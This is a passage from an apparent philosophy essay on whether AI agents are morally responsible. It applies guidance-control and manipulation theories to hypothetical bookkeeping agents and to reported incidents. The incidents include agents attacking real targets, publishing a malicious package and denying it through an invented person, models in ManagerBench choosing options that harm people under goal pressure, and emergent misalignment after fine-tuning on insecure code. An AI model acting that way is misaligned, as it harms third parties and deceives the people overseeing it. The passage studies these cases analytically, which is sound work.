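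The software developer Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. He is right that the conditions made the attacks possible, as AISI also accepts. But agents in the other 112 runs had the same internet access and did not attack real targets. A defendant who pleads duress has to show that a reasonable person might have done the same, and it does not help her if most people in her position did not.

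The difference between the models also counts against blaming the conditions. Mythos 5 took the actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. These numbers need some care because the runs were not fully independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

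In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think that the task had no solution within its proper scope. Those agents have a better excuse than the others, because they had a false belief and were under pressure from a task that seemed impossible. But AISI reports the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. It is also unclear what the agents believed. In the most serious case, according to the technical report that Willison quotes, the agent appears to have thought that the real software project was part of its task. When someone publicly identified the code as malware, the agent denied it and had a second invented person support the denial. This is consistent with the agent thinking that everyone was a character in an exercise, but also with it knowing that it was deceiving real people.

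The clean runs are limited evidence, because some of those agents may have solved the task or never thought of attacking anyone, and so never faced the choice that the others did. Testing whether an agent could have held back requires returning it to the moment of decision and seeing what it does. Anthropic has done roughly this with its own incidents. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, copies of the same model declined the next step about 23 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 declined every time. These were single steps in a session that another run had begun, but both models faced the same false statement about the internet and the same difficult task.

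## Whether the system could respond to reasons

Anthropic replayed its incidents and tested what would have made a model stop. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a similar test for people, as a thought experiment, which asks whether the process behind an act could have responded to reasons against it. If it could not, the agent may have an excuse even without force, ignorance or threats.

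### Guidance control

According to Fischer and Ravizza, an agent has guidance control of an act if the process that produces it is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Whether the process is the agent's own usually depends on how the agent acquired it, which matters most for fine-tuning. Responsiveness has two parts, which *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) illustrates with a concert ticket.

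Suppose you buy a ticket for $50. If the same process would let you see a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, it has some receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons. But it would be very hard to make sense of someone who saw that $5 million was too much but not that $6 million was. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require regular receptivity, which means that the reasons the agent would recognise form an understandable pattern and include some moral ones.

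The other part is reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. The process is weakly reactive if there is at least one possible situation in which it operates, you see a sufficient reason not to buy, and you hold back for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza defend this low standard by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a process that can react to one reason can react to any. Holding people responsible only when they would always act on the reasons they saw would also have an awkward result, because nobody could then blame a person who knowingly did wrong.

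Fischer and Ravizza test the process that produces an act because of a kind of case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt invented. In one such case, Jones keeps some money for his own reasons, while the Devil stands ready to make him keep it if he shows any sign of wavering. The Devil never has to act, so Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. This suggests that responsibility depends on how the act actually came about.

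Fischer (2006) explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that the imagined situations still matter, but only as evidence about the actual process. Similarly, a glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody will ever drop it. This approach suits language models quite well. With the random draw switched off, a model should give the same output whenever it receives the same text, so in that exact situation it could not have done otherwise. The firm can still find out what the model would have done if the text had contained a reason to stop.

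### Fred and Tony

The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks weak reactivity is too low a standard for responsibility. His example is Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years. Fred would leave if his house were on fire, so he meets the standard, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that he is responsible for staying in on an ordinary day. Fischer replied that he could accept a stricter standard based on "spheres of responsiveness", under which reacting only to extreme reasons might not be enough, but he admitted that the boundary would be hard to draw. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* also argues that responsibility requires much more control than Fischer and Ravizza think.

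Todd and Tognazzini object to the other half of the test, which requires a regular ability to recognise reasons. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he cannot recognise yours as one. He seems to meet the requirement, since nobody recognises every reason, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that anyone who recognises one reason of a certain type can recognise others of that type. But the example could be changed so that Tony cannot recognise anyone's pain as a reason and can recognise every other type of reason. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that, to be responsible, an agent must at least be able to recognise the reason that actually counted against the act.

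The relevant reason for the bookkeeping agent was that the client had not consented, so stopping at a payment of £4 million would not show that the agent could respond to that reason.

### Testing the four histories

A firm could turn the thought experiment into a procedure:

1. Hold fixed the weights, the instructions and everything else the agent had before it, including the planted line in A and the false statement in C.
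2. Add a decisive reason against paying. Here, the client writes from her usual address that the invoice is wrong, that the money is for her staff's wages, and that nobody may pay it out.
3. Run this version a hundred times, and the original version a hundred times for comparison.
4. In each run, record whether the agent registered the refusal and, separately, whether it paid.
5. Repeat with weaker and stronger reasons to see whether the responses form an understandable pattern.

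The reason has to be decisive because reasons do not always settle which option is best, as Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. If the client had written only that she would prefer to wait, the agent might have given more weight to the supplier's deadline, and paying would not show that it was unresponsive. Kozlovski discusses a framework that adapts Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to AI. It requires the whole system, people included, to respond to the relevant human reasons, and it requires some person to understand the system well enough to take responsibility for it. Under that framework, a machine's responsiveness helps to keep a person responsible, so a machine could pass the test without becoming responsible itself.

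The comparison runs are included because models are partly random. Fischer distinguishes the ability to do otherwise from the possibility that something else happens by accident. If the agent withholds payment in three out of a hundred runs regardless of what the client writes, those three runs are not reactions to her refusal.

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how to read such results.

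| History | Pays in the original version | Registers the refusal | Pays despite the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (planted text) | 97 | 90 | 86 |
| B (training for speed) | 88 | 30 | 65 |
| C (false statement) | 99 | 96 | 4 |
| D (nothing unusual) | 93 | 94 | 58 |

In C, the process works very well. The agent has guidance control of the original transfer, and any excuse it has comes from the false statement. Fischer and Ravizza treat knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility, so an agent can have guidance control and still plead ignorance.

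The agent in B usually fails to register the refusal. Suppose it registers the refusal in 30 runs and holds back in 27 of them. The extra training then seems to have damaged its receptivity but left its reactivity largely intact. If a reminder to read clients' messages raised the number of runs in which it registered the refusal from 30 to 95, the agent was able to recognize the reason but wasn't checking for it. If nothing raised that number, the agent would resemble Tony, and Todd and Tognazzini would presumably excuse it. An attributionist might answer that failing to notice what clients want is itself the agent's flaw.

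In both A and D, the agent registers the refusal and often pays anyway. But suppose the firm deletes the planted line from A, keeps the client's email, and finds that the agent now pays in only 3 runs out of 100. Then the line was suppressing a response that the agent otherwise makes, whereas D has nothing comparable to delete.

Taken literally, Fischer and Ravizza's test implies that even the agent in A had guidance control, because the refusal stopped it in 11 runs in which it would otherwise have paid. But that is a weak response to such a strong reason, and it invites Mele's objection. The agent in A would probably fail a stricter standard, and the agent in D, which the refusal stopped in 35 more runs, would be borderline.

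### Seeing the harm and choosing it

The results in D are rather like some that real models have produced. In *MANAGERBENCH*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) had six language models, two of which were tested in two settings each, act as a manager choosing between two options. One option meets the manager's goal but harms people in 5 or 15 per cent of cases, and the other harms nobody but misses the goal. In one scenario, the model can bring in a wheat crop before a storm by speeding up the harvesters and shrinking the safety zones around field workers, some of whom will suffer sprains and cuts. The scenarios add pressure with statements that competitors already do this, or that the system may be replaced if it misses the goal. In a control set, only cheap furniture is at risk.

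The researchers separately asked the models which option was more harmful, on a scale where 1 means that the goal-directed option is much more harmful and 4 means that there is no difference. People gave an average of 2.14 when the harm was to humans, and the models' averages ranged from 1.07 to 2.99. Five of the results show how little this had to do with what the models chose:

| Model | Harm rating | Avoids harming people | Meets goal when only furniture is at risk | Avoids harming people when told only the goal matters |
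|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.07 | 7% | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.46 | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1.83 | 87% | 44% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.99 | 96% | 13% | 90% |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models perceive harm well enough but give it the wrong priority. Qwen3-8B rated the harm most severely and avoided it least often, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it least severely and avoided it most often. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, several models were receptive to reasons but not reactive enough to them.

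The furniture scenarios can serve as a rough comparison. Qwen3-8B nearly always met its goal in both sets, so putting people at risk hardly changed what it did. GPT-4o gave up its goal in 44 per cent of cases to protect people and in at most 3 per cent to protect furniture, so it did respond to the risk to people, though inadequately. Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest model, but it did not distinguish very well between harming people and damaging furniture, since it usually refused to do the latter too.

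A model that recognises harm when asked about it might still not consider that harm when making a choice. Some of the models' written reasoning suggests that they did consider it. In a scenario where the profitable option would lead to evictions, Qwen3-8B wrote that "the ethical cost is there", noted that the evictions would be hard to trace to the project, and chose the profitable option. Simhi and colleagues selected such passages as illustrations, so the passages do not show how often this happened.

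Whether the gap between seeing a reason and acting on it excuses a model or counts against it depends on why the harm had so little influence. Fred, whose compulsion keeps him indoors, sees that he has reason to go out but cannot bring himself to do it. A weak-willed person could act on the reason but gives in to something else, and an indifferent person sees the reason but does not much care. Only Fred has much of an excuse. All three may act the same way on a single occasion, so telling them apart requires finding out what else would change their conduct. Only extreme reasons would overcome a compulsion like Fred's.

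The models responded to much smaller changes. All of them avoided harm more often when it occurred in 15 per cent of cases instead of 5, and several, including GPT-4o and Gemini, were more willing to cause it when the gain was 50 per cent instead of 10. This looks more like a trade-off in which people's injuries count for little than like compulsion. In most of the published examples, the models' reasoning ends by recommending the harmful option. Weakness of will would be a better description if they had concluded against that option and then chosen it anyway.

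A developer could also say that the models were obeying. The operator set the goal, and the scenarios said that company leaders favoured the harmful option. Gemini's fall from 56 to 1 per cent after an instruction that nothing but the goal mattered suggests that obedience strongly influenced its choices. If a manager injured workers whenever his employer insisted, people would blame them both. The models also had only two options, so they could not propose a safer way to harvest the wheat, as a human manager might.

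A gap between judgement and conduct is not always a fault. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models rate patients' responsibility for habits such as smoking almost exactly as people do (4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 for people), but refuse to act on those ratings in healthcare decisions. A doctor who holds a smoker responsible for smoking may have a good reason to treat him like any other patient. The gap in *ManagerBench* is more troubling because it is hard to think of a comparable reason for letting farm workers get hurt.

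### Which process to hold fixed

The procedure assumed that the agent in A was running the same process with the planted line as without it, which a developer could deny. Fischer and Ravizza's definition refers to the same kind of process but doesn't specify when two runs count as the same kind. If the process in A consists of the weights and standing instructions, it usually responds well to a client's refusal. If the planted line started a new process, that process pays in 86 out of 100 runs regardless of what the client says.

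Philosophers who ask what counts as a single AI mind face a similar choice. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend the view that the individual is a model as it runs on a single conversation. They also compare two views that draw the boundaries using "personas", which correspond to regions of a model's internal activity. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), one view counts a stretch of a conversation within such a region as a candidate mind, and the other groups together all the stretches, from any conversation, in which the same model occupies that region. On either view, a hostile prompt that pushed the agent into another persona would bring in a different candidate, but a forged invoice that left the persona unchanged would not. Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for such personas preliminary.

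*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character's mind emerges from the exchange between the user and one or more models, and is not intrinsic to any model. On this view, an attacker who talked to the agent at length would be helping to sustain the character he was exploiting.

These are theories of minds, and the process behind an act need not have the same boundaries. A more practical reply is to fix the boundary of the process before running the test, and to include whatever will still be there for the next task. For the bookkeeping firm, the process is then the weights and the standing instructions, and the planted line is part of the circumstances. If the boundary could be drawn after a failure, a developer could always say that the input had started a new process, and would never find a fault in the old one. The hidden trigger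 that an attacker has trained into a model may be an exception if researchers can show from the model's internal activity that different machinery takes over, because they would then have evidence of a separate process besides the failure itself.

### Keeping in step with reasons

A thermostat turns the heating off when the room is warm, but nobody thinks it recognises a reason to. Some sceptics say that machines act only in accordance with reasons, never for them. Fenoglio describes this position and Keshet shares it. It is a fair objection to the procedure, because Fischer and Ravizza's definition of reactivity requires the agent to do otherwise for the reason it recognises.

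Further runs can at least rule out cruder explanations, such as that the agent has merely learned to stop when it sees the word "dispute". Such an agent would stop when the client writes that she no longer disputes the bill, and pay when she writes that she has never heard of the supplier. If the agent instead pays in the first case, stops in the second, and also stops when the client's sister writes that the client has died, it becomes hard to describe what it is responding to without mentioning consent. A thermostat does much worse on this kind of test, because a match held under it will make it turn off the heating even in a freezing house.

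This will not satisfy someone who thinks that acting for a reason requires consciousness or real understanding, but that objection again supports exempting machines in general, not excusing this transfer. Those who accept Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's account of control can treat the results as evidence of control, while agreeing that responsibility requires more.

### What written reasoning is evidence of

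Recording whether the agent recognised the reason is the hardest part of the procedure. If the client's email reliably makes the agent stop, the agent must have registered it in some way. If the agent pays, it may have missed the refusal, like Tony, or seen it and carried on, as an indifferent person would. Its written reasoning can show which happened only if that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the output.

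Models often don't mention things that influenced their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues (not *The Shadow Self*), which found that models trained to reason mention their reliance on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. The agent's silence about the client's refusal is therefore weak evidence that the agent missed it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that the stated reasoning of models built to reason at length is generally more faithful than that of other models, but not entirely so. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model defends the same answer to two contradictory questions, using a different argument each time.

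Models also write reasoning that makes no difference to their answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which models kept producing reasoning long after their answers were settled. An agent might write a thoughtful paragraph about the client's wishes when it was already going to pay the invoice. The same paper notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it, and *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Paying an invoice is easy, so the bookkeeping agent may not need its written reasoning. The firm should therefore trust that reasoning less than it would trust the working for a difficult calculation.

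The firm can test whether the agent's written reasoning affects what it does. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* does this by inserting errors into a model's reasoning and checking whether they affect what comes next. The firm could insert a sentence stating that the client has refused, and see whether the agent still pays. *Position* (2026) describes a check closer to Fischer and Ravizza's test: change the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. Suppose the agent in D writes that the supplier's deadline left no time to ask for approval. The firm can change the prompt to make the deadline a month later. If the agent still pays at once without asking, the deadline does not explain why it skipped approval.

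## Fine-tuning compared with manipulation and upbringing

The firm could run every test of responsiveness without knowing how its agent came to be the way it is. Fischer and Ravizza think this history matters too, because guidance control also has an ownership condition, which requires the process behind an act to be the agent's own. Hypnosis or brainwashing might give a person a way of making decisions that responds to reasons as well as anybody's. Fischer thinks she would still not be responsible for what she does as a result, because whoever did this bypassed her, and "the mechanisms that issue in one's behavior must be one's own" (quoted in Gudmunsen 2023, *Artificial Moral Agency*).

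A developer who blames the transfer in B on the firm's extra training can appeal to this condition. The firm changed the model's weights without asking it whether speed mattered more than checking, so perhaps the haste belongs to the firm rather than to the model. Philosophers have tested the same idea on people, using invented cases in which someone else causes a person to have certain values.

### Sally, Ernie and Plum

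In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) set out the best-known of these cases, including Alfred Mele's characters Chuck and Sally. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but was not wholehearted about it, so he freely set out to become wholehearted, and succeeded. Today he stalks and kills a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth when she went to bed last night. While she slept, a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's but left her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, which surprises her. On reflection, she finds that the desire fits her values perfectly and sees no good reason to hold back, and she kills him that afternoon.

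Sally and Chuck now have much the same values and may be equally able to respond to reasons. Yet many people judge that Chuck is responsible for the killing he committed but Sally is not responsible for hers.

Mele's character Ernie never had other values to lose. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the exact state of a deterministic universe to assemble a fertilised egg that will grow into Ernie, who will bring the event about. Diana does all her work before he is born and never interferes with him afterwards.

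Pereboom's four cases, mentioned earlier, connect manipulation of both kinds to ordinary life. In each of them, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists who can control Plum's brain remotely press a button just before he considers what to do, and this makes his reasoning strongly egoistic.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically, intending this result.
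3. Plum grew up in an egoistic society that gave him the same tendencies.
4. Plum acquired the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, and nobody manipulated him.

Pereboom argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next, so if Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, he is not responsible in the ordinary world either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible is that factors beyond his control determined his decision in all four cases.

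### The manipulation argument and two replies

Most manipulation arguments have a simpler form:

1. The manipulated agent is not responsible for the act.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility distinguishes the manipulated agent from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So an ordinary person in a deterministic world is not responsible either.

Compatibilists have to reject one of the premises. Those who give the soft-line reply accept that the manipulated agent is not responsible but argue that manipulation differs in a relevant way from ordinary causation. Those who give the hard-line reply accept that there is no relevant difference and conclude that the manipulated agent is responsible.

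Some soft-line theorists say the difference is that someone manipulated the victim, and others say it is that the manipulation bypassed the victim's capacities. The first view has trouble with Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changed her overnight in much the same way. She seems no more responsible than Sally, but nobody manipulated her. The second view has trouble with Ernie, because he had no capacities for Diana to bypass when she manipulated him. De Marco and Cyr describe a general worry that whatever condition a soft-line theorist adds, an opponent can probably invent a victim who meets it.

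Harry Frankfurt took a very hard line, holding that responsibility depends on what is going on in a person's head around the time she acts, and that the origin of her motives is irrelevant. This is hard to believe about Sally, so other philosophers have tried to make the reply easier to accept. Michael McKenna starts with the ordinary Plum and argues that an open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that he is responsible, so she should be undecided. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, she should also be undecided about the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists control. McKenna also points to real people who change radically without choosing to, as some new parents and religious converts report.

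Elsewhere McKenna suggests that a manipulated agent can be fully responsible for what she does after the manipulation but responsible for fewer things. Chuck is responsible for the killing and for being a man who enjoys it, whereas Sally would be responsible only for the killing. Other philosophers think such an agent is less to blame for the killing itself. Montminy and Tinney say the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists control is less to blame because it is harder for him than for most people to do the right thing.

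A philosopher can also judge the cases differently. Fischer excuses Plum when the neuroscientists intervene in his adult life, because the process that leads to the killing is then not Plum's own. But he holds Plum responsible when they programmed him from the start, because that programming did not override anything and, in his view, the resulting process can still be Plum's own. Pereboom objects that it can hardly matter whether the programming took place seconds or decades before the killing. Fischer's distinction is easier to defend if it depends on whether Plum already had values of his own when the neuroscientists intervened, and not on how much time passed.

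### Whether designers manipulate what they build

Developers design AI systems deliberately, so some philosophers compare the systems to manipulated people. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's view that autonomy depends on an agent's history. They argue that a robot could have every capacity moral agency requires and still lack autonomy because engineers produced it.

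Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two ways of limiting someone's choices. Suppose a man secretly arranges things so that his neighbour can do nothing except harm a third person. The neighbour may still be responsible, because he may want to harm that person anyway. But if the man manipulates his neighbour's mind so that the neighbour cannot conceive of doing anything else, Courtenage thinks the neighbour is not responsible. He argues that designing a machine resembles the second case, because the design determines what the machine will seek and how it will choose.

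People design companies too, but Courtenage exempts companies from the argument because their members have wills that the design did not determine. Directors can rewrite a company's policies to reflect values that its founders never had, but a machine that rewrote its own code would still judge the changes by standards from its original design.

His one concession is that a design might be weak enough to leave a machine responsible. His example is a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how from happy people. He does not say how weak a design would have to be.

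This concession may matter more for language models than Courtenage suggests. He usually describes a design as a plan that specifies a goal and the means to reach it. A developer who trains a language model specifies much less. She chooses the text, examples and rewards, and the training process finds weights that do well on them. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves note that programmers are often surprised by what their programs do after learning. This makes the comparison with Diana less convincing, because she knew exactly what Ernie would do. But surprise does not by itself show that the design was weak, since nobody expected what the storm would do to Natalie either.

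Gudmunsen's thesis criticises Hakli and Mäkelä for answering the wrong objection. Hakli and Mäkelä say they do not object to determinism, and that an agent is autonomous if its choices come from its own authentic goals and values. Frankfurt and Fischer could agree with this and still think that a designed agent's goals are authentic. To answer Frankfurt and Fischer, Hakli and Mäkelä need to identify something in a designed agent's history that is missing from an ordinary human upbringing.

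In the thesis, Gudmunsen proposed a condition of this kind, that an agent is not responsible for an act whose causal source is something another agent did. He borrowed the idea of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's soft-line reply. Parents decide to have a child, but they do not determine in detail what the child will do, and evolution and chance contribute a great deal. The actions of artificial agents usually have no comparable influences apart from their designers. Gudmunsen concluded that no designed system of the time was responsible, and that letting a system evolve was the most promising way to build one that could be.

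Gudmunsen's later article, *Designing responsible agents* (2025), is more permissive. It argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories constrain their design much more severely than others. Under Frankfurt's theory, a designer only needs to give the agent the right capacities. Under the condition from Gudmunsen's thesis, she also has to avoid being the causal source of what the agent does, which is far more difficult.

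None of this implies that any existing machine is responsible. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires the capacity for moral thought. Many animals may have free will in this sense but largely lack that capacity.

### Whether the model had a self to override

All these arguments treat design as a single event, but developers build language models in stages. When pre-training begins, there is nobody to manipulate, so the natural comparison is with Ernie. But Diana created Ernie to perform one deed, while most pre-training text comes from people writing for their own purposes. In that respect, pre-training is more like the egoistic society that shaped Plum.

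A pre-trained model can continue a story in the voice of a saint or a murderer, and may not have settled values of its own. If it does not, the fine-tuning that turns it into a helpful assistant forms a character without overriding one, much as an upbringing does. The bookkeeping firm, however, added its own training to an assistant the developer had already produced. If that assistant usually asked for approval, the firm's training displaced that habit, and B starts to resemble Sally's case.

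Whether fine-tuning is more like upbringing or manipulation depends on whether the model already had a settled pattern for the training to displace. It can't depend on the technique, because the developer and the firm may have used the same one. The firm could check for a settled pattern by giving the model's earlier weights some of its old bookkeeping tasks. If the earlier model sought approval in 95 tasks out of 100, the firm's training overrode a settled pattern, but if it did so in only 40, the model was already careless and the training made it more so.

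Even if the earlier model was reliably careful, B differs from Sally's case. Sally remembers being kind and is surprised by her new desire, so she has a warning that something is wrong and a chance to see a doctor before she does anything to George. The agent in B probably doesn't remember being more careful, so its haste would not seem odd to it, which makes its excuse slightly better than hers.

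Fine-tuning also usually produces a new set of weights and leaves the old set in storage, as if the psychologists had altered a copy of Sally and left the original asleep. Less would then be lost, because the kind Sally would still exist. But the copy would not have chosen Chuck's values any more than Sally did. Keeping the old weights may therefore affect whether anyone has been lost, but it does not settle whether the altered model's haste is its own.

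Some philosophers also worry that such a drastic change might replace Sally with a different person. De Marco and Cyr note that others have argued against this. If it were true, the woman who killed George would have begun to exist that morning, with no earlier self for the psychologists to override, and her case would be closer to Ernie's. The same would hold for a model if retraining changed it so much that it no longer counted as the same system.

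Whether training can wrong a model is a separate question. A model may not need an earlier self to be wronged. Chomanski, whom Gudmunsen's thesis quotes, argues that designing artificial people with an overwhelming desire to be servants would be manipulative, because their designers would have decided for them how they will live. These people would have had no earlier plan of life for the designers to override. But even if designers wrong an agent by giving it a desire, the agent could still be responsible for how it acts on that desire. A man whose parents pushed him into banking may have a complaint against them, but that does not excuse him for stealing from the bank.

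### The transfer in B

The developer can make her best case by adopting Fischer's combination of replies. She can argue that the model's care was its own because the original training formed its character, but its haste was not its own because the firm's later training overrode that character. On this view, the agent would deserve credit for the payments it held back before the firm retrained it, but no blame for the £40,000.

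This depends on a contrast that is clear for people but much less clear for models. Sally's values could change in ways that did not bypass her, such as by reading a book, arguing with a friend or regretting something she had done. The psychologists bypassed all of that. The model had no such way of revising its weights, and the developer's training changed them as directly as the firm's did. If training bypasses a model, then the care it learned from the developer is no more its own than the haste it learned from the firm.

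The developer might reply that the original training came first. But Ernie's dispositions also came first, and philosophers disagree about whether he is responsible. If training makes a disposition foreign to the model, the agent in D has the same excuse, because it fails to seek approval as a result of something in the developer's own training. If only a customer's training has this effect, the developer needs to explain why it matters who did the training.

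Fine-tuning would be more like what happened to Sally if the firm consulted the model and ignored its answer. Before training, the firm could show the earlier model the examples and ask whether they were a good way to handle clients' money. Suppose the model replied that they would lead to unauthorised payments, gave reasons, and held to this view when pressed. If the firm then trained the objection out of the model, it would be overriding something like a judgment. If the firm instead corrected its examples in response, it would be treating the model more as a good parent treats an older child. The history of B does not mention any consultation, and the model might not have objected.

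So the answer for B depends on which system the developer means. If she means the weights she originally supplied, she needs no excuse for them, because they did not make the payment. That defence is limited, because a model that becomes reckless after a little training for speed has a weakness that its developer should tell customers about.

If she means the weights that made the payment, their history is a poor excuse. Any stronger excuse has to come from what the training did to the agent's abilities. If the agent can no longer register that a client has refused, it may well be excused, but it would have the same excuse if a storm had damaged its weights. If it can still register a refusal and act on it, McKenna's suggestion about Sally seems the most reasonable. Assuming that the agent can be responsible for anything, it is responsible for the transfer but not for having become hasty,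 which is the firm's responsibility.

The firm is also in a poor position to complain. Patrick Todd imagines a God who creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill Jones. It would be strange for God to blame Ernie for this, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not to blame at all. King replies that this would make everyone else's blame just as inappropriate, so it cannot explain why God's blame seems especially objectionable. King's reply fits B well. The firm rewarded the agent for skipping checks, so it would be hypocritical to blame the agent for skipping one. The client did not reward the agent for this, so her complaint is as good as it was before.

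### When narrow training spreads

So far B has involved one change, a preference for speed over checking. Fine-tuning can change much more than the customer asked for. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiments in which Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment. They took models already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them on answers containing code with security flaws. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised for programming.

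Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational, and neither had this effect. The first result shows that fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. The second is more informative, because those models were still learning to write flawed code. The apparent purpose of the code seems to have made the difference. Slipping insecure code into a working program does harm, unlike writing it to help a class on security. One plausible explanation is that the models learned a general disposition to harm the people they were answering, which then appeared in other conversations. The comparison does not prove this, but it counts against the idea that the toxic answers were unconnected side effects of learning bad programming habits.

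If that explanation is right, the toxic answers are attributable to the fine-tuned model in the thin sense that they come from a standing disposition, one much broader than the training data. A firm that found its agent hasty after training would therefore be unwise to assume that the training had changed only how it handles payments. The agent might also have become less honest about whether it had checked anything.

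Emergent misalignment is also a difficult case for soft-line theorists who focus on the manipulator. The psychologists wanted Sally to have Chuck's values, and Diana wanted Ernie to do what he did, but a customer who fine-tunes a model on insecure code may not want it to abuse anyone. If manipulation excuses its victims because they carry out someone else's intention, the model might have an excuse for the insecure code but not for the abuse.

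In a thesis, Gudmunsen argues that intentions do not matter in this way. Suppose Diana foresees that placing the egg in Ernie's mother, Mary, will also change what Mary values and does twenty years later, although Diana has no interest in this. She seems to have manipulated Mary as well. Fischer also thinks that a creator's intentions make no difference to whether the created person is responsible. If they are right, the model is responsible either for both the toxic answers and the insecure code or for neither. That seems correct, since the same training produced both, and the model had no more control over one effect on its weights than over the other.

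*Re-Emergent Misalignment* says in its subtitle that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment", which suggests that it weakens restraints added by earlier safety training. The fine-tuned model would then be more like Kingston, whose drink weakened his resistance to a desire he already had, than like Sally, who received a new desire. It would also be harder to call the bad behaviour foreign to the model, because safety training would have been holding back a capacity that the developer had also put there, through pre-training. But as with Grok's posts, a model can be able to write abuse without being inclined to.

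### A tumour and its removal

In 2003, Burns and Swerdlow reported the case of a man whose sexual offending appeared with a brain tumour and stopped when surgeons removed it. Many people feel that the tumour, not the man, was to blame. The removal seems to support this, because it appears to have restored his real self. A developer could say the same about B if retraining the agent on careful examples ended its haste.

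The comparison is closest where engineers can stop a model's bad behaviour by suppressing a feature inside it, as surgeons cut out a tumour. But a feature that makes a model careful might be just as easy to suppress, and few people would conclude from this that the care had never belonged to the model.

Reversibility is a poor test of whether a change is foreign to an agent. Mele also imagines the psychologists making Chuck as kind as Sally. His cruelty would disappear overnight, but it would still have been his own before they arrived, since he had worked hard to acquire it. A change can also be foreign without being reversible. Sally would be no more responsible for killing George if the psychologists could never restore her old values.

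The test also counts too many of a model's dispositions as foreign. Developers can train many habits, including good ones, into a model and then train them out again. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning reversed good behaviour. If reversibility showed that a disposition was foreign, the models' earlier good conduct would have been foreign to them, and so would the bad conduct that replaced it if further training could remove that too.

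The man's life before the tumour more likely makes the tumour case persuasive. His offending departed from an established way of living, and removing the tumour restored it. For the agent in B, the nearest equivalent is the earlier model's record on approvals. A long record of seeking approval is some evidence that the haste was a departure, whether or not anyone can reverse it.

This still does not settle whether the man was responsible while he had the tumour. Morse holds that this depends, as with any tumour, on whether he could still act rationally. If he could not, he had an excuse, which would be just as good if surgeons had been unable to operate. Even if he could, he may be less to blame if the tumour made resisting much harder.

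The firm can reverse the change in B in two ways. It can restore the developer's original weights, which is like dismissing the hasty bookkeeper and hiring her careful twin. Or it can train the present weights further on careful examples, which is more like treating the man with the tumour. Only the further training would show that this model could become careful again. If it worked, the firm would still have to test the model on letters and files as well as payments, because training meant to restore one habit could also change others.

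## Measuring which cause was the source of the output

If the firm retrains the agent from B and it stops acting hastily, that is good evidence that the earlier training contributed to the transfer. But the supplier's invoice, the firm's instructions and the developer's original training contributed too. A developer who says that the fine-tuning "did it" is making the stronger claim that it was the real source of the transfer and everything else was background. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several measures that might test such a claim.

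### The source of a theft

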